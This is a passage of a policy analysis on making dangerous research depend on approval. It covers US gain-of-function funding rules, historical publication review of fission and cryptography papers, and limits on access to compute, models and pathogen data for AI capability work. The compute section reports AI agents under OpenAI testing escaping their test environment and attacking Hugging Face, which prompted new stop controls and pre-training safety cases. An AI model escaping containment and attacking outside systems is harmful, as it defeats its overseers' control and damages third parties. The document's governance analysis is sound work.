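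- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of natural molecules;
- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
- making the agent resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
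- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research is dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. It is only potentially dangerous if it could produce such an outcome and such harm, but the risk is not substantial. Under the policy, potential means a non-trivial likelihood in the view of relevant experts, so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

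The requirement of serious harm to society matters most for work such as the tuberculosis studies. A new drug-resistant strain clearly matches the third outcome on the list. Whether an agency can fund the study depends on how likely that outcome is and whether the strain could cause serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions. Under the policy, reviewers can also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures.

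Earlier US policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new rules could apply to research on any biological agent, according to a law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This makes it harder to avoid review by choosing an unlisted organism, but it also leaves more to judgement. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules worried that the vague wording would make it less clear what the government would support.

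### How a proposal moves through the review

Under the United States Government policy, a proposal passes through several people before the national body sees it.

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and signs an attestation before applying for money.
2. If the project may be dangerous, the researcher and a review committee at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate, and the institution attests that the researcher has classified it correctly.
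3. The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals it is considering, and can flag a project that the researcher and institution missed.
4. For a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the institution's committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that they will not produce the prohibited outcomes.
5. A single independent review body, which serves all the agencies, studies these documents and sends a recommendation to the agency. It should do so within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for emergencies and urgent national security work.
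6. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the plan becomes part of the grant terms, and the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following it.

Researchers still have duties after they receive funding. If a project turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. This rule gives some protection against results that reviewers did not predict, but it depends on the researcher recognising such a result and being willing to report it.

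An agency has to wait for the body's recommendation, so the advice works as a gate. The deadline does not weaken the gate much, because a project still undecided after 90 days keeps waiting instead of being approved automatically.

The policy does not state outright that an agency must follow an unfavourable recommendation. But the body's task is to make sure that a project is not in the prohibited category, so an agency that funded a project against its advice would have to defend its own reading of the definition. Others could scrutinise that decision, because the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and the agencies must report on the reviewed projects to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the federal budget office.

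### What happens to people who give false answers

Most projects will never reach the national body, because the researcher will attest that they meet neither gain-of-function definition. The system therefore depends heavily on these attestations. The body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year. If a researcher files one false attestation a year for four years, and the body always audits the full 25%, the chance that it audits at least one of the four is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

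That is the best case for enforcement. The policy permits audits but does not require them, so the real rate could be close to zero. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing at the maximum rate would require the body to examine 2,500 of them, or about ten every working day, which could overwhelm a small staff. An auditor who sees only a carefully worded proposal may also not notice what the researcher left out.

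An institution or researcher who breaks the rules may lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Grant terms must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a reference to the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the money recovered.

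Reckless disregard of the truth is enough for liability under that law, but an honest mistake is not. Calling a requirement "material" in a contract does not settle whether it is, since courts also look at whether the violation would really have affected the decision to pay. Still, the possibility of a lawsuit gives universities a good reason to take the forms seriously, though it may make them too cautious. An institution could lose years of funding if it wrongly clears a project, but only a few months if it sends a harmless one to review. Many will choose the delay, and the national body could receive many proposals that do not need its attention.

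Under the policy, an institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research, including privately funded work that the funding ban does not cover, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. The government only recommends that institutions with no federal money set up similar oversight, but warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. It acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

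### Computational research

Under the United States Government policy, a scientist can still use federal money to design a new virus on a computer. The restrictions begin only when the scientist plans to make it. This exemption for computer design does not cover work involving a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines biology and AI, but the group has no role in approving projects.

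There is a case for this boundary. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, most designs would probably fail in the laboratory, and the same methods help scientists develop vaccines and drugs. Reviewing every computational biology project would also leave reviewers less time for experiments that could directly cause an outbreak.

The boundary works only if the person who makes the virus needs a federal grant. Someone else could obtain the design, or the software that produced it, and do the laboratory work with other money or in another country. A similar exemption for dangerous AI capability research in general would exclude most of the work a funder wanted to control. A model that can carry out cyberattacks is already dangerous as a file, with no later laboratory stage at which a reviewer could step in.

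### What an AI funder could copy

Some funders already attach conditions to AI research, though for other purposes. The US National Science Foundation pays for much of the country's academic computer science, and its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* limits whom grant holders may work with. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme asks applicants whether they will develop or use AI. It can require an ethics review before it signs a grant, and the reviewers' requirements then become part of the contract. Stanford University has held back some internal AI grants until an ethics panel finished its review. These arrangements show that funders can add a review without designing a new grant system, but none of them sets a level of AI capability above which a project loses funding.

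Attestation would be the easiest part of the pathogen policy to copy. Every applicant could state whether the project is intended or likely to create a dangerous capability, and the university could sign as well. This takes little effort for most projects, which don't involve such capabilities. It also creates a record that the funder can check later, if the form includes specific questions about what the team will train, what data it will use and what it will release.

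The plan to change risky experiments would also be useful because it would let a review body approve part of a project, which the 2020 fetal tissue board could not do. Suppose a team applies for money to train a model that finds flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. A review body could keep most of the project's defensive value by recommending funding for the part that finds and reports flaws, on condition that the team drops the rest and does not release the model.

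The duty to stop after an unexpected result may matter even more in AI than in biology. A team might discover halfway through training that its model can write working attacks, although nobody taught it to. The team would discover this only by testing, so the grant would have to specify which tests to run and when, and what result would require the team to stop and inform the funder.

A public funder could apply these terms across an institution, as NIH does with gene splicing. A university that accepted a government AI grant would then have to review, or at least report, dangerous capability research that a company sponsored on its campus. Universities with large corporate contracts might turn down the grant to avoid this requirement. The condition would therefore work best where the funder provides a large share of the money, or something else the university cannot easily replace.

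Private foundations cannot use the False Claims Act, which protects government money, but they can write their own contracts. A foundation could pay in instalments and release each one after checking that the team had followed the plan. This is more practical than recovering money the team has already spent. Foundations could also agree to share the names of grant holders who gave false attestations, so that a researcher refused by one could not simply apply to another. Such an agreement would need a fair way to contest an accusation.

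Funding conditions do not affect AI companies that do not apply for grants. Governments also buy AI systems, however, and the pathogen policy's warning about future contracts suggests that an agency could refuse to buy from companies that carried out dangerous capability research without review. The effect would depend on how much a company valued government business compared with what it expected to earn from the research.

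An AI funder would have most reason to change the timing of the US policy. The government suspended projects first, then wrote the detailed rules, and gave itself another three months to appoint the reviewers. A funder that only wanted to screen out dangerous projects could appoint its reviewers and publish its guidance before the condition took effect, and set an end date for any temporary suspension. A funder that wanted a de facto ban might prefer the American order, since research can stay suspended until the review body exists, but harmless projects, like some of the tuberculosis studies, would probably stop as well.

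## Making approval a condition of publication

A funder can refuse a project before it starts, but a journal editor usually first sees a paper after the experiments are over. Rejecting the paper may keep the results from spreading but can't undo the work. Requiring approval for publication therefore blocks research only if researchers expect a refusal early enough to change their plans, and would rather drop the project than finish it without publishing.

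A simple calculation shows how much this requires. Suppose a project costs a researcher *C* in time and effort, a journal paper is worth *V*, and the chance of refusal is *p*. After a refusal, the researcher can release the paper elsewhere, which is worth *A*. The results may also have a value *W* that does not depend on publication, for example in a product. The project is worth doing if

(1 − *p*)*V* + *pA* + *W* > *C*.

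The table uses invented values of 10 for *V* and 4 for *C*.

| What the researcher can gain without the journal | Chance of refusal that stops the project |
|---|---|
| Nothing | More than 60% |
| Release elsewhere, worth 3 | More than about 86% |
| Release elsewhere, worth 5 | None, because even certain refusal leaves a gain |
| Use in a product, worth 5 | None, for the same reason |

Whether review deters a project depends on how likely the researcher thinks that particular project is to be refused. Editors who rarely refuse anything can still deter work that plainly breaks their rules, as long as researchers know the rules in advance.

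### The fission papers

Physicists first tried to withhold research on nuclear fission in 1939, and failed. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use the research to build a bomb. He and his friends proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals, to establish who discovered what and when, and that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

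Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. An inaccurate American press report had suggested that the main finding was already public. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and worried about losing credit and funding to those who did not. The plan failed when this one leading laboratory published in April 1939, and the paper helped prompt scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

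The second attempt began in 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded a division of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to set up a publications committee. Breit ran its subcommittee on fission. Journal editors sent him papers they had doubts about, and he circulated them to the other members before telling the editors whether to publish. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and reports complete cooperation. According to Weart, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks, although his committee still released papers it considered harmless.

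The war made scientists more willing to accept this. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. In March 1946 the editor of *Physical Review* listed 18 letters and articles that their authors had held back, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of these, which the journal had received in early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. They appeared in April 1946, and their authors still received credit for the work, with two of them sharing a Nobel Prize five years later.

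Withholding results probably did slow Germany down. Enrico Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. But in June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter that described the first step towards making plutonium. Weart says its authors had not seen the connection with fission. A system that depends on someone noticing the danger will miss papers like this one.

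The committee never tried to stop fission research. The US government was paying for the work and soon employed most of the people doing it, which Smyth says reduced the number of papers sent to the committee almost to zero. By 1942 nearly three-quarters of American physicists were working on military problems, according to TIME's *Science Hush Hushed* (1942). The case is good evidence that editors acting together can keep results out of print in an emergency, but it is little evidence about whether they can stop the research itself.

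Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. According to a historical account quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to a Soviet fission discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States was building a bomb. Breit seems to have understood the risk. In an interview, AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled saying that his subcommittee dealt with isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. A body reviewing AI papers would face a similar problem if it published a precise list of the methods it considered dangerous.

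### The cryptography review

In the late 1970s, academic computer scientists began publishing powerful new methods of encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that other governments would adopt codes it could not break. In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a fine and two years in prison. The office withdrew the order after protests.

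The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then convened a group to find a compromise. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the group rejected compulsory review and recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that the voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

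By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. So few objections, which the agency had no power to enforce, would not deter many researchers. The NSA worried that a paper reporting a radical breakthrough might get through, partly because journals were considering manuscripts while the agency reviewed them. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, most of them knew each other, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did.

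Researchers were also under some pressure to cooperate. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) noted that Bobby Inman, a former NSA director who had moved to the CIA, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it. Grant terms placed a firmer obligation on some researchers. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation required Leonard Adleman to submit any results that might need classification before he published them, and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. He did not have to wait longer if reviewers had not decided by then, so the default favoured publication. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for another researcher, Ronald Rivest, and negotiated a different version.

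In 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). A case that year showed how easily people could bypass the system. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption, and Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish. The agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Someone who had read it for Merkle gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

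*Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) repeated a claim that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox denied that pressure from the agency had influenced its decision. If the claim was true, the agency's buying power, rather than the review, held up the paper. Some scholars complained to Markoff that the NSA had discouraged cryptographic research, while others found the arrangement workable. Nobody counted how many projects were abandoned.

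### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, to examine the manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

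The board could not compel either journal, but both held their papers while officials looked, unsuccessfully, for a workable way to give the full versions to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

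The review delayed publication by a few months. It could not prevent the experiments, which were already complete. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference before the board gave any advice. Flu researchers stopped similar work for about a year from January 2012, but under a separate voluntary pause. The board had to look for a way to share the withheld parts of the results while two finished papers were on hold. A review body that wants editors to publish only part of a result needs a working system for sharing the rest before the first difficult paper arrives.

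### Trial registration

Medical journals dealt with the timing problem by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before they began. Companies had been hiding trials with unwelcome results, which made their drugs look better than they were. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if investigators had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and trials already under way had until September 2005 to register.

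The editors later reported that ClinicalTrials.gov, then the largest registry, held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect, an increase of 73%. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000. Investigators had ten months' notice, and drug companies badly wanted papers in these journals because doctors read them. Editors only had to check that a trial had a registration number with an early enough date, not judge whether the trial was wise or safe.

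Even so, many journals enforced the rule poorly. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trials from leading general and specialist journals and found that researchers had properly registered only 147 before the trial ended. Registration is also easier to accept than required review, because anyone who files the information receives a number and no one can refuse the trial. But journals could check for approval in the same way. They already ask researchers who study human subjects to state that an ethics committee approved the work.

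### What AI conferences can refuse

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020. Its rules that year allowed it to reject a paper, however good the science, if the work reinforced unfair bias or was primarily intended to cause harm or injury. Most research on dangerous capabilities would be acceptable under those rules, because its authors usually have a legitimate purpose.

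NeurIPS organisers reported that four of more than 9,400 submissions in 2020 were rejected on ethical grounds of any kind. The conference later replaced its impact statement with a checklist. The 2024 version asked authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS would reject a paper without the checklist, but authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. Authors had to disclose what they had done about a risk, but the conference set no level of danger above which it would refuse to publish.

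The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended that publishers record the papers they reject because of risk, along with the subfield and the authors' institutions. Such records would help authors predict rejection. The institute also warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote them only after finishing the work.

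In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) argue that ethics review in language research concentrates on harm to individual subjects and pays less attention to wider social effects. Of the 48 people in the field who completed their 2022 survey, 77% considered misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent it, while about 23% tried to choose tasks they thought were harder to misuse. Those who considered misuse mostly did so while choosing ideas or writing papers, and less often after submission. The sample was small and self-selected, but the pattern suggests that requiring approval for publication would influence researchers most while they were still deciding what to work on.

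Journals have somewhat clearer procedures for hazardous biology. *Nature* and its sister journals ask authors to declare dual-use research of concern, and editors can consult security advisers before making the final decision. There is no comparable agreement in AI on which results count as hazardous. Publishers have sometimes acted after protests. In 2020, researchers pressed Springer to drop a paper on a supposed way to predict criminality from photographs of faces, but they objected to bias and poor science rather than a dangerous capability.

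The number of submissions is another obstacle. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 in 2025, over 200 times the yearly number of cryptography papers that NSA reviewers faced in 1982. A conference cannot send every paper to a security specialist, so it depends on authors and ordinary reviewers to flag the few that raise security concerns.

### Routes around the editors

Machine learning researchers can post a paper on a preprint server before any conference has reviewed it. The moderators of the main server check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not peer-review it. Other researchers can read the paper the same week, build on it and cite it. If a conference later rejects the paper, the author loses some prestige, which matters to a student looking for a job, but the results are already public. In the calculation above, *A* is therefore close to *V*.

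Authors would have more to lose by posting preprints without approval if conferences then refused those papers. Preprint servers could also require an approval number for restricted topics, though authors could still post on a personal website or a code-sharing platform. Governments would have difficulty preventing this, partly because US courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

Companies can announce results on their own blogs, in as much detail as they choose. Some have voluntarily held back dangerous material. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and initially withheld the largest version. Hagendorff observed that other organisations were already offering similar tools to the public, such as an Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence website that could write fake news on any topic. OpenAI's restraint therefore had little effect on what a malicious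 user could obtain, just as one dissenting laboratory was enough to defeat Szilard's plan.

A publication condition has even less influence on industrial research that nobody intends to publish. A company that trains a model to find and exploit software flaws can sell access to it or use it internally, and may prefer to keep the method secret from competitors. Refusing to publish a paper about it would do the company very little harm. The condition might affect companies indirectly, because some researchers want to publish and may avoid employers whose work they cannot present. That pressure would be weak where companies pay high salaries and have the most advanced computers.

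### Designing a stronger condition

The main outlets would need to adopt the same rule and announce it together. If one large conference accepted papers the others refused, it would attract those papers, and the others would lose submissions without stopping any research. The 2005 rule worked because investigators could not easily find equally good alternatives to the journals that had joined. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found AI publication norms fragmented and often contradictory, and called for a common approach across countries. It would be practical to start with an agreement between the few conferences that matter most for academic careers, then add the preprint server their authors use.

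The rule should apply before the work begins. The institute also proposed that authors publish their expected results in advance, as many psychologists do. For dangerous capability research, authors could instead file a short description with a review body before training a model, stating what they expected it to do, and wait for approval if the project fell into a restricted category. These filings would have to stay confidential, at least at first, because a public registry of planned work on automated hacking would reveal to attackers which ideas specialists considered promising.

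Editors also need questions they can answer without being security experts. Hagendorff suggests judging risky results by the size of the possible harm, how soon it could occur, how easily people can get the knowledge and how much skill they need to use it. Those criteria suit a review body with time and expertise, but two editors could easily apply them differently. A conference could ask authors the simpler questions of whether the project fell into a listed category and, if so, whether a review body approved it before training began. A program could check the approval number and date automatically.

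Some authors will discover a dangerous capability by accident, too late to seek approval first. If the rule barred their papers permanently, they would have a reason to hide the discovery or describe it vaguely. Conferences could accept a late application from authors who reported the result promptly and released nothing in the meantime. They could also copy Breit's promise by recording the original submission date, so that an author who waited for review would not lose credit to a competitor who published first.

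Even a narrow rule would sometimes delay defensive work. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out, cryptographers improve their systems by sharing them so that others can look for weaknesses, and secrecy could leave many weaknesses in AI systems undetected. A paper that reveals a new attack may be the quickest way to warn the people who run vulnerable systems. The review body would need to send such findings directly to the affected developers and set a date after which the researchers could publish.

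## Making approval a condition of access to computing power, models and data

A company that pays for its own research and doesn't submit papers can ignore the conditions that funders and journals set. But it can't build a dangerous AI capability without processors, and it usually also needs an existing model to start from and data to train it on. Whoever controls one of these can refuse the company access before the work begins, though the refusal only matters if the company can't get the same thing elsewhere.

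### Computing power

The companies that train the largest models own or lease their data centres. Public computing facilities mostly serve academics and small firms. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to distribute computing time provided by government agencies and companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The European Union's EuroHPC programme offers researchers and start-ups time on its machines.

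Applicants to such programmes generally describe their project and the computing time they want, and reviewers consider whether the work is worthwhile and whether the team can use the machine. There is no public record of any of the three refusing time because a project might create a dangerous capability. The programmes could easily add this risk to their reviews, since applicants already write a plan and the facility controls their accounts.

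A reviewer can also learn something about a project from the amount of computing time it uses. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it is trained on. The table compares training a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch with fine-tuning, or retraining, the finished model on a smaller, specialised collection of text. It assumes that each processor can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that an hour on one processor costs $3.

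| | Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Processor-hours | About 4.4 million | About 29 |
| Cost | About $13 million | Under $100 |
| Time | About six months on 1,000 processors | Under four hours on eight processors |

These figures are idealised. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can take far more computing than fine-tuning on fixed text. Even so, the first project needs 150,000 times as much computing as the second. Requiring review above a certain amount of computing time could catch most attempts to build a new frontier model, but it would miss someone who downloads an existing model and retrains it on attack code.

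Commercial cloud companies that are not bound by the approval condition could also supply the processors for either project to anyone with enough money. A public facility can therefore block little besides large projects by academics who have no other source of processors.

A review body has more power when it controls the computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI later opened a more secure route and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for their teams to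 move them to safer systems.

By November OpenAI had also built a central control that could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). The control is part of the computing system, so research teams do not each have to build their own. A public review body would need similar control, or an agreement with the machines' owner, to stop a project that had changed after approval.

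### Models with fewer safeguards

Someone who can't afford to train a model can build on one a developer has already trained. With many leading models, customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. The developer can make the public version refuse dangerous requests and give approved customers a less restricted one. Security researchers often need the less restricted version because checking whether a software flaw is serious can involve writing an attack that exploits it.

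OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to powerful cyber models in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to everyone. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests, and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. In each case the developer decides who qualifies, and rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to.

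NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes more systematic rules for AI software used in biology. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, would sort tools by risk and set access accordingly. It suggests criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and ways to verify applicants' identities. It also notes that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. A provider can read the requests an approved user sends and withdraw access if they don't match the stated purpose, whereas a grant committee may see only a proposal and an annual report.

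The US government has also restricted access to models, apparently without settled criteria. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that an officially voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory approval system. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest frontier model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seemed to be available only to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The writer, a former White House staff member who worked on the administration's AI strategy, believed that even the officials did not know what developers had to do to satisfy them. He expected them to keep refusing approval until somebody wrote a standard.

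The author may not be neutral, since his essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. But a review without criteria can block a product much as the missing ethics board blocked IVF research. The block on Fable was much shorter, however, and Anthropic released an updated version in September.

Vetting customers does little to restrict research inside the company that made the model. Its staff can work with the model before anyone adds safeguards, and they are often the people best able to make it more dangerous. For outsiders who are refused access, the main alternative is a model that anyone can download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The analysis examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 82.5% had at least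 one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain.

Academic groups develop many of these tools and get professional credit for releasing software openly. They would receive less credit for a restricted service, and would have to pay for staff to vet users and keep the service running for years. Funders who want managed access would probably have to cover that cost.

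### Pathogen data

Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, but users can add it later. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that could evade immunity. The experiment is evidence that data affects what a model can do, and that excluding data gives little protection once that data is public.

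*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes controlling hazardous data before it becomes public. It sorts newly created data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), based on what an AI system could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. The paper calls its examples preliminary.

| Level | What an AI system could learn | Example of the data | Proposed access |
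|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Most data from ordinary biology | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Genetic sequences of these viruses | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Measurements of how strongly a virus binds to human and animal tissues | Accredited users, with hardware keys |
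| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Transmission rates of different variants in animal experiments | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Sequences of variants that experiments have shown to have these properties | Screening before access, under the strictest security |

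At the two highest levels, scientists would use the data in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code. The data stays inside, and only results that pass a check can leave. If someone trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the model's weights should also stay inside. A single approval would then control access to the data, the computing power and the resulting model. The secure systems would need enough processors to train AI models, and the paper proposes that Congress pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories could comply.

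The review would start before a scientist collected any data. The lead researcher would classify the project, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and would itself review some of the more concerning types of experiment. Researchers could appeal decisions to an independent body. The paper includes these protections because existing NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and hard to challenge.

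The rules would apply to all scientists, including those without government funding. Congress would have to pass a law to do this, although NIH could begin with its own grant holders. Early review is important because nobody can recall hazardous data from the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes the endorsement only as support for data controls in general.

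The main scientific uncertainty is whether the levels identify the right data. The framework puts plain genetic sequences in a lower level than measurements of what a virus does, on the assumption that such measurements are especially useful for building dangerous models. But some existing models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If that approach keeps improving, developers could obtain the same abilities from data in BDL-1, or from older sequences that the framework does not cover. According to the paper, the levels would then need revision.

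The controls could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) gives the example of studies that measured how changes in the virus's spike protein affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Scientists needed these results quickly, but the framework might have restricted them. The proposal would lift restrictions on pathogens that cause a significant and continuing outbreak. Officials would still have to decide when an outbreak qualified, and they might take several weeks, during which open data would have been useful.

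Requiring approval for access to data is better suited to biological capabilities than to cyber ones. New pathogen data is hard to replace because producing it takes a laboratory, money and considerable skill. For hacking, huge amounts of computer code and many descriptions of known flaws are already public, and developers can set up software for an AI system to practise on.

### Approval inside AI companies

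The leading developers have their own processors, models and much of the data they need, so an outside review body has little to withhold from them. In practice, their own managers decide whether a training run goes ahead. Until recently, even OpenAI's formal risk process concentrated on products. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied to models the company had deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those it used internally.

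After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved its reviews earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continued. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and did not claim that it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

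Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to train a model. The team must show why the run is acceptably safe, and a reviewer who finds the argument unconvincing doesn't have to prove that the run would cause harm. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague first looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. A run also pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.

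Three vetoes are more useful than one only if the reviewers think independently. Suppose a run is too dangerous to continue, and each reviewer has an even chance of stopping it. At least one will stop it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if they judge independently, but only 50% of the time if all three follow the chief executive's lead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

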